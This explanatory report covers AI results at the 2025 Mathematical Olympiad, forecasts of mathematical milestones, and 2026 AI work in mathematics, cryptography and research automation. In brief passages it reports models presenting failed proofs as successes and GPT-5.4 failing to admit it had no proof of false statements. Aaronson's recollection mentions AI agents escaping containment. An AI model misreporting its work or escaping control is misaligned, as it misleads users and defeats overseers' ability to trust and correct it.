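Before the 2025 contest, AI had already solved problems with difficulty ratings above 25. Google's Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, and the hardest problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 was rated 40. The 2025 contest had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it could not show whether the new models had matched or surpassed AlphaProof.

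Problem 3 was the hardest that the models solved, but it gives way to the obvious approach. It concerns functions f on the positive whole numbers for which

f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a)

for every a and b, and asks for the smallest c such that f(n) is never more than cn. The natural start is to set a and b both equal to n. Then f(n) divides nⁿ − f(n)^f(n), and since it obviously divides the second term, it must also divide nⁿ. Trying prime numbers next shows that, unless f(n) always equals n, every value of f is a power of 2. A little more work gives c = 4. Both models followed essentially this route, as people do.

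Problem 1, which involves covering a triangular grid of points with lines, was easier for people than for the models. A person can see that on any grid with at least four points to a side, one line must run along an edge. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so it is enough to study the triangle with three points to a side. The models proved this too, but with paragraphs of algebra where Chen's solution uses one sentence. Epoch AI suspects that the models were making up for a lack of spatial intuition.

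In problem 6, the solver has to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Leaving a diagonal uncovered takes 4,048 tiles, but the best arrangement takes 2,112. None of the models found that number, and proving that it is the minimum is harder than finding it. According to Willison, six of the 630 contestants got full marks on the problem.

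The AI company Harmonic also solved the first five problems, with a system that writes formal proofs as AlphaProof does. Since a dedicated system can match the score, the score alone is poor evidence of general reasoning. Any stronger evidence would have to come from how the other two models achieved it.

Epoch AI's title goes too far, though. Before the contest, Epoch AI had given a 60% chance that a language model would solve three problems, and a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or produce a creative solution. Models then solved five, including problem 3. That problem was unusually easy for its position, which makes the 5% forecast understandable, but the models still did better than Epoch AI had expected. The best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had fully solved only one of the problems Chen rated between 15 and 25, even with several attempts at each.

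Epoch AI credited the new models with greater reliability because they solved five problems with one submission each and no gaps in the logic. Earlier that year, models had presented almost every failed proof as a success. Epoch AI considered the improvement relevant well beyond mathematics, in any field where a program can't check the work but people generally recognise a good result.

### What followed outside mathematics

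Programming contests provided the first test of OpenAI's claim. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score* (2025) reports that OpenAI's entry in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, would have placed sixth among the 330 human contestants. That put it in the 98th percentile, up from the 49th a year earlier. The 2024 entry had relied on a model tuned for the contest and a hand-built testing strategy. In 2025 OpenAI used several general-purpose models, and Brown said the best of them was the unmodified IMO model.

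The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), for university teams, followed in September. Willison reports that OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems, one more than the best human team, and that an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10. OpenAI's released model, GPT-5, answered 11 correctly. An experimental model chose which solutions to submit and solved the last problem on its ninth submission.

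GPT-5's 11 correct solutions weaken the case for crediting the Olympiad methods. Hsu told Scientific American that the work behind the IMO result was "not in GPT-5", so a model without it had found as many correct solutions as the best human team. The methods may have helped only with the hardest problem and with choosing among solutions, and even that assumes the experimental model used them.

| Date | Result outside mathematics | Link to the Olympiad methods |
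|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI's models place sixth at the IOI | Documented: the best model was the IMO model |
| August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5 and claims gains in coding and writing | None: the methods were not in GPT-5 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5 solves 11 of 12 ICPC problems | None |
| September 2025 | An experimental OpenAI model solves the twelfth | Supposed |
| September 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solves 10 of 12 | Partial: a related version won gold at the IMO |

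The IOI result is still evidence of breadth, since AlphaProof could not have entered the contest. But programming is the field most like mathematics in the way that matters most for RL, because a computer can run a program and test its output. OpenAI's ICPC models could test their own code before submitting it. Success in programming is therefore weak evidence of ability on problems where checking an answer requires judgement.

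The link between success in mathematics and performance on long agentic tasks is mostly assumed. Hsu said that her team used the same infrastructure as the rest of OpenAI, including the group behind ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. But teams can share infrastructure without sharing a training method, and OpenAI had already launched the agent when the IMO result came out. Anthropic's Claude models also did especially well on agentic tasks while lagging in mathematics.

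Writing is the hardest of these abilities to check. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* calls the model the company's most capable yet at writing, but the Olympiad work was not the reason for that either. Wei was proud that the IMO model could keep a proof consistent over five to ten pages, which many models could not do in a report, but called its style "a little atrocious". Its clipped sentences were hard to follow, though the logic was sound. Wei said the team had not put much effort into readability in such a small project, so the style may not reflect a limit of the method. It does show that a model can learn to write proofs that satisfy expert markers without learning to write well.

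On problem 6, OpenAI's model returned "no answer" after a great deal of computation instead of giving a false proof, and Wei, a member of OpenAI's team, hoped that this honesty would carry over to everyday questions. Models released later showed it only partly, even in mathematics. When *Beyond Benchmarks* asked models to prove false statements in 2026, GPT-5.4 usually neither objected nor admitted that it had no proof, though the newer GPT-5.5 did better.

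It is unclear how much the Olympiad work contributed to these models. In The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said that an improved version of the gold-medal model would be released within months and that OpenAI had never released a narrowly focused model. GPT-5.4's high score on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad shows that a publicly available model can write olympiad proofs, but not whether the methods behind the gold-medal model produced that ability or improved anything else in GPT-5.4.

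## How well did forecasters predict mathematical milestones and what they would mean?

Most of the well-known forecasts from 2022 gave AI a small chance of winning IMO gold by 2025. A forecaster can be wrong about when AI will reach a milestone, what it implies about AI in general, or both. Someone who expected gold in 2035 could still have been right that it would reveal little about AI's ability to give legal advice. Simon and Newell made both errors in their 1957 predictions.

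### Half marks, three years early

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose group had helped create the MATH benchmark, ran a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. They expected it to rise to 12.7% by June 2022, 21% by June 2023, 31% by June 2024 and 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt thought at the time that the 2025 forecast was surprisingly high.

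Google's Minerva reached 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts were due. If Google had published the result a day later, the forecast for 2022 would have looked much more accurate, but the one for 2023 would still have been far too low. Steinhardt (2023) places the 2022 results in the far right tail of what forecasters had thought possible, in *AI forecasting two years in*.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes came to about $20 per person per question. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record. Its members gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score for 2026 would be above 50.3%.

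The best score on LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its publication, a precedent that might have helped forecasters. Few people had seriously tried MATH by August 2021, so a low score was weak evidence of how hard it would be to raise.

### The bet on Olympiad gold

Later that year Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that AI could destroy humanity, disagreed about how likely an AI was to be able to win gold at the IMO in at least one of the years from 2022 to 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) specifies that the AI had to be built before the contest and work within the contest's time limits.

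Christiano had started below 4% and raised his estimate to 8% after looking at old problems and medal thresholds. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, but for a slightly different event. A public challenge required the AI to be open-source before the contest, while Yudkowsky wanted to forecast only whether the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano treated Yudkowsky's answer as exactly 16%.

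*Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a copy of a play-money prediction market on the bet, includes what appears to be Christiano's rule for conceding. Under this rule, he would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July 2025 had fully solved enough of that year's problems for gold. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's results met this condition, and Christiano confirmed that the answer was yes.

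The Brier score is a common way to mark such forecasts:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

| Forecast | Score, given that AI won gold | Score if it had not |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.846 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.706 | 0.026 |

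Yudkowsky's forecast of the gold medal was better than Christiano's, but a forecast of 50% would have beaten both. One event can't show that Christiano's 8% was unreasonable, because events with an 8% chance happen about once in 12 tries. By Christiano's own accounting, Yudkowsky earned one bit of credit for giving the event twice the probability, and Christiano would have earned about an eighth of a bit if there had been no gold medal.

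Other forecasts were closer. Early traders on the market put the chance at 58%, until one of them bet it down to 40% and called the price a bargain. A commenter on Christiano's post guessed 30%.

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of those years, and this forecast did well. His rule for picking the hardest problem usually chose problem 6, but chose problem 3 if that was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Under this rule, the hardest problem was problem 3 in 2024, which AlphaProof failed to solve, and problem 6 in 2025, which neither gold-medal model solved. Another commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, came close to describing the 2025 result, writing that a dedicated AI might score 35 points on a problem set like that of 2015 without being anywhere near able to solve problem 6, a combinatorics problem.

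The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included experts in the subjects it covered and superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly about geopolitics. Its IMO question was in which year an AI would win gold. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave the actual outcome a 2.3% probability and experts gave it 8.6%. The experts' figure is close to Christiano's, but they forecast a year and he answered a yes-or-no question about a four-year period, so the match may be partly luck.

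### An unsolved problem, expected in 2054

Forecasters made larger errors about research than about contests. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to another, the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a long-standing open problem of this kind until about 2054, but it did so 21 months after the survey. Todd himself had given a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027, an estimate he calls "woefully off".

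Todd belonged to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group of experts and superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. In 2025 the institute asked them how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, about 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Experts disagreed widely about the 2040 date, with a quarter putting the chance at 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation in forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

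These forecasts are hard to score because of the rules for resolving them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, and it took seven for the Poincaré conjecture. Mayland therefore gave only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The Navier–Stokes solution cannot meet the two-year rule before September 2028, so everyone who gave a low figure for 2027 will probably score well even though they got the spirit of the question wrong. If the institute takes seven years again, the same will be true of low figures for 2030.

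The forecasting site Metaculus set a different condition in *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), which requires an AI to settle a problem independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. The median forecast is December 2035, though from only 17 forecasters.

Some people did predict it. Mayland gave weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. The timing was about right, though it was a rival that solved one. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with a similar prediction in July 2025, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

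Other forecasts were too early. *2025 in AI predictions* records Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. No model did. Nine months later, that forecast looked better than the experts' median of 2054, but its Brier score is still 0.36.

### What people said a success would mean

When forecasters predict mathematical milestones, they usually don't say what would follow, but Christiano did. In 2022 he thought there was a 25% chance of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He wrote that an IMO gold by 2025 might raise this to 40%. It would also raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very fast jump from ordinary AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI, from 30% to 50%.

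With his 8% for gold, these numbers show how strong he thought the evidence would be:

chance of gold if transformative AI comes by 2040 = 0.40 × 0.08 / 0.25 = 12.8%

chance of gold if it does not = 0.60 × 0.08 / 0.75 = 6.4%

The likelihood ratio is 2, so Christiano expected gold to be moderate evidence that general ability was close. If no AI had won gold by 2025, his 25% would have fallen only to 23.7% on the same numbers, because he already expected that outcome.

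He added that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in, and didn't bear much on deep facts about intelligence. He also said in advance that he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. By his own rule, the medal should have moved his probability for 2040 to between 25% and 40%. He conceded the bet, but that doesn't show whether he made that change.

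In a 2023 discussion, Christiano wrote that IMO gold as early as that year would lead him to expect transformative AI well before 2030. He thought IMO problems were much easier than research but not very far from the work that scientists need to do. Another participant, who had bet on gold by 2026, said that once AI could beat people at mathematics, people would no longer be better at anything fundamental. Others argued that because a computer can check proofs, an AI could learn mathematics by practising alone, and might end up superb at it but incompetent at most real-world tasks.

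AlphaProof fits that last description well, but the gold-medal models of 2025 do not, because they could attempt any task in words and one of them did very well in a programming contest. The claim that nothing fundamental would remain also proved wrong, at least at first, because OpenAI's model could write sound proofs but still wrote badly.

A forecaster can also define general intelligence in terms of mathematical ability. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes the programmer Victor Taelin, who offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could. The prediction failed, but even if it had come true, only his definition would have connected proving theorems to general intelligence.

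In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls a forecast that many of his colleagues would have endorsed twenty years earlier. They thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligence would take over the world without warning. They expected to see signs first, such as AI agents breaking out of containment, and then AI solving major mathematical problems, "even the Clay Millennium Problems", at which point it would be time to panic.

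When OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, Aaronson stood by the test he had named. He wrote that his position was the sceptical one of 2006, updated for events since then, and that the singularity (a runaway acceleration of technology driven by AI) had already started, though very unevenly. He conceded that he had been wrong about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and Yudkowsky had been right. He accused other sceptics of denying that they had ever named such a test and then choosing a new one.

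Aaronson's recollection is weaker evidence about forecasters than Christiano's post, because he wrote it down after the event and gave no names or probabilities. The colleagues were also waiting for several signs together, and Aaronson was reacting to the escapes from containment as well as the mathematics. Still, he held himself to a standard he could easily have dropped. The old test was a reasonable way to decide whether to pay attention, but it gave no reason to expect that solving an equation would lead to ability in law or medicine.

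Todd made a different kind of mistake, about progress within mathematics. He thought there might be a large gap between FrontierMath, whose problems are hard but have known answers, and open problems, which he expected to need new insights. So when FrontierMath scores rose, he did not raise his forecast for open problems enough.

### Whether expectations for mathematics and for general AI moved together

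If researchers saw mathematics as a sign of general ability, their forecasts for the two should move together. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 738 AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. They asked when AI could match the best human entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition, and when it could routinely find and prove theorems good enough for top journals. They also asked separately about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

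Between the two surveys, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. The average shift over the 32 tasks in both surveys was only one year. The forecast for the Putnam was among those that moved earlier the most, but the forecast for publishable theorems moved less than the one for high-level machine intelligence. Expectations for mathematics rose along with expectations for AI in general, but so did expectations for writing a best-selling novel, and ChatGPT's arrival between the surveys could explain all of these changes.

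The wording of the question also mattered more than a year of progress did. Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers when machines could do every occupation, instead of every task. The answer in 2023 was 2116, about 70 years later than the date for every task, although the two questions should give similar dates. Small differences between a mathematical forecast and a general one therefore mean little.

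The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes an April and May 2026 survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AGI. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected AGI by 2050 and gave a 25% chance of it by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a rough 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

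In 2025, the panel's median estimate of the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 was 60%. The panel therefore thought AI was about three times as likely to solve such a problem by around 2040 as to match good professionals in all areas, and did not expect the first to bring about the second.

The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. These are small changes for nine months in which AI improved quickly in mathematics and much else. The second survey closed four months before the Navier–Stokes result, so it didn't measure the panel's reaction. Several other forecasters did shorten their general timelines in November 2026.

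### Were the errors on mathematics unusually large?

Steinhardt's contest included three benchmarks besides MATH, so they can be compared. The last column compares odds rather than percentage points, which can mislead because a score of 73% has less room to rise than one of 13%. A score of 50.3% means odds of about 1 to 1 that an answer is right, and 12.7% means odds of about 1 to 7.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Odds of a right answer, as a multiple of the forecast |
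|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.0 |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | 1.6 |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | 1.1 |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | 0.8 |

These forecasts were by far the furthest off on mathematics. The tournament forecasts were also further off on mathematics, though less clearly. Experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 15% on the two mathematical questions, MATH and the IMO, and 34% on MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading long passages. For superforecasters, the averages were 6% and 14%. But superforecasters gave the MMLU result a lower probability (7.2%) than the MATH result (9.3%).

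Todd's October 2026 scoring covers later forecasts and a wider range of subjects. A model's time horizon in the table is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
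| Time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Economic growth and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

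Almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters and the public most of all, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. At the end of 2025, Todd's worst miss was in programming, where the score was already 30 points above his forecast for the end of 2026, compared with eight points in mathematics. FrontierMath became the bigger surprise only in 2026. Todd blames his misses on two general mistakes. He assumed that progress would partly return to its slower pace before 2024, and he treated small gains on low scores as small progress, when a rise from 2% to 4% can be as significant as one from 10% to 20%.

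Other forecasters were close on the same benchmark, FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey whose median forecast was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same people missed by 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions that its author made that January. The one about software tasks already looked too cautious by early March, but the prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal did not look too cautious until months later, and the verdict on it is less clear.

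Forecasters underestimated AI in general, and mathematics stands out mainly in the early benchmark forecasts and the forecasts about open problems. Even the early pattern depends on the choice of questions. Steinhardt's group designed MATH to be hard for the models of 2021, so scores had a lot of room to exceed forecasts and hardly any to fall short. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) covers a broader set of 111 questions about AI, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. It cites an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, towards expecting progress too soon. In the 2022 tournament, the same experts who underestimated AI were far too optimistic about another technology. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the actual figure was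 0.01 million.

The wrong forecasts also cover only four separate cases. Christiano, Yudkowsky, the market's traders and the tournament's participants all forecast the gold medal of 2025. Steinhardt's forecasters, Samotsvety and the tournament's participants all forecast performance on MATH. The other two cases are FrontierMath and the Navier–Stokes problem. All but MATH followed the rapid improvement in reinforcement learning that began with o1 in 2024, and anyone who failed to foresee that improvement was likely to be wrong about all three.

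## How far does general ability match the mathematical results of 2026?

By the end of 2026, AI had settled several famous open problems. Researchers also tested that year's models on cryptography, software, AI research and office work. The models did best where a computer or a mathematical argument could confirm the result, and they usually did worse the further the work was from mathematics.

### What AI proved, and with how much help

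In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With four points the maximum is five, formed by two equilateral triangles that share a side, but nobody knew how fast the maximum grows as n increases. In 2026 OpenAI tried a new model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the model found a proof that resolved this one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that this was a general-purpose model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this question.

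People had been much more involved a year earlier. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Terence Tao and three other mathematicians worked with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes computer programs and improves them by a process modelled on evolution. They gave it a new problem every day or two for a few months and learned to write better prompts.

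OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced ten mathematical results in late summer 2026, before its release. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, one of them improved a major limit on how tightly equal objects can fit together in many dimensions, for the first time since 1978. People prepared the papers with the model's help, and the model translated every proof into Lean.

The Navier–Stokes result of 8 September showed that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The human contribution is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen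 that work. On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, written with extensive help from AI, that blowup can happen without any outside force.

On 6 October OpenAI released a much larger set of results. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the 722 papers into 372 groups. Reports of the total differ partly because some count papers and others count groups. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI says it fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

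After OpenAI chose the problems, people contributed little to these results. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

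The October results included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) says stunned leading mathematicians. It is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and both limit the error in a standard formula for the number of primes up to x. The full hypothesis limits the error to roughly the square root of x, and the weaker one to roughly x^θ for some fixed θ below 1. If x is 10²⁰, the full hypothesis allows an error of about ten billion, while the weaker one, with θ at 0.9, allows about a billion billion.

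A proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. Sixteen months earlier, Daniel Litt had cautioned that the Olympiad gold medals did not clearly mean AI would prove the hypothesis soon.

The last of these results, VP ≠ VNP, concerns the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 matrix, each is a sum of about 2.4 billion billion products, and the sums differ only in their plus and minus signs. A standard shortcut finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, as Aaronson recounted in a blog post that week. Both proofs have Lean versions.

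### Cryptography and software

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Its security rests on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, so breaking it is close to pure mathematics. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys.

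Breaking a cryptographic scheme with n bits of strength takes about 2ⁿ steps, so going from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes an attack about 18 billion billion times faster. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this weakness. The model found it in 60 hours with about $100,000 of computing, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day. Nobody had yet deployed HAWK, so the attack endangered no one's data.

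The same skills have helped secure software. In October Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it had to fix bugs first. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) compares this with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took 20 person-years to verify.

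A program that reads item i from a list is safe only if i is always a valid position in the list. Testers can try a million inputs and miss the one that breaks this rule. A proof covers every input, but it establishes only the stated claim. One of Claude's proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error if they do one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. It doesn't show that the library does what its users want.

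HAWK and the software proofs are good evidence that mathematical ability is useful outside pure mathematics. They are weaker evidence of general reasoning, because both tasks end in an argument or proof that others can check. The software proofs are formal in the same sense as proofs in Lean.

### AI research

AI research combines work that a program can check, such as whether code runs, with judgements about which experiments are worth running and what their results mean. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) measures how much of this research the company's coding agents can do.

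EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often agents finished tasks delegated by its researchers without human intervention. On tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The odds of success rose almost threefold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones.

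The kind of task affected agents' success at least as much as its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. A single success rate for "AI research" therefore hides large differences between tasks.

It also makes the trend hard to interpret. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed the kinds of tasks they gave agents. Suppose, for illustration, that agents do only those two jobs and their success rates stay at 79% and 25%. If monitoring grows from 10% of tasks in March to 40% in October, the overall rate rises from 30% to 47% even though the agents haven't improved. The figures could also understate improvement if researchers came to trust their agents and gave them harder tasks of the same length.

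Agents can also be useful when they need some help. OpenAI had published an earlier version of this data in September. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The total number of successes was therefore more than twice the number agents achieved alone. The Rundown AI points out that the September charts left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could have raised or lowered the reported success rates.

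OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep them. But the agents fail at more than half of the tasks a colleague could finish in an afternoon, far below the standard that OpenAI's internal model set in mathematics.

### How long a task can agents complete?

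AI forecasters often measure a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known figures, based on benchmark tasks. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from these figures greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

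One of Naam's comparisons uses a success rate of 80%. An estimate that converts general benchmark scores into METR's measure gives the best models as of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the horizon in Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

OpenAI's two time ranges allow a rough check. Take the middle of each range as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, so that the second is twice the first, and assume that each doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by the same number:

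odds at length 2t = k × odds at length t

In October the odds of success were 0.46/0.54 = 0.85 on the shorter tasks and 0.35/0.65 = 0.54 on the longer ones, so k is 0.63. An 80% success rate means odds of 4. Raising the odds from 0.85 to 4 requires halving the task length about 3.4 times, from 2.8 hours to 16 minutes. The table shows the same calculation for both months.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
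| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

So Naam's 12 minutes is plausible, though the estimate is fragile. If the success rate on the longer tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes; at 40%, it would be 2 minutes. The trend also depends on the success threshold. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than extrapolations predict, and the table shows the same. But the 50% horizon has grown fast, doubling about every five months.

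The ratio of 133 also exaggerates the gap because it compares the best model from any company to OpenAI's record with its own agents. When Naam matches the estimate to the models that each company was using, the ratio falls to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Both ratios still depend on converted benchmark scores. According to Todd's scoring of forecasts, models reached an 80% horizon of three hours in April, which is still 15 times as long as 12 minutes.

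An 80% threshold is also harder to reach on real work than on a benchmark. Some tasks in a company are impossible for an agent to finish alone, perhaps because the instructions are wrong or only a colleague has the password. If 15% of tasks are like that, an agent has to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are, no agent can reach 80%. Benchmark designers remove impossible tasks, so part of the gap may come from the workplace and not from the model. Naam's post includes replies to an objection about impossible tasks and to the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison.

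Naam is right that benchmark horizons are a bad guide to how long an agent can work unsupervised, but the size of the error is much less certain than a figure like 133 suggests. Naam attributes the error partly to benchmarks needing tasks whose results a program can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over messy ones, even within computer science.

### Work at a research institute

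Epoch AI tested models on messier tasks by giving them its own staff's work. In the first round, in October, six models tried 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against a list of requirements for each task. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task to a model.

The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) stress that this doesn't mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job, because the requirements they met may have been the easy ones. For example, models could suggest promising directions for research but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. When Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, with many examples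 to follow, it put so much information into the chart that it was hard to read. The models were better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that involved judgement.

A model can have a high average score without finishing any task. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 65%, it meets all ten about 1% of the time. At 82% this rises to 14%, and at 95% to 60%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why a model can improve for a long time before anyone can stop checking its work, and why the change may then come quickly.

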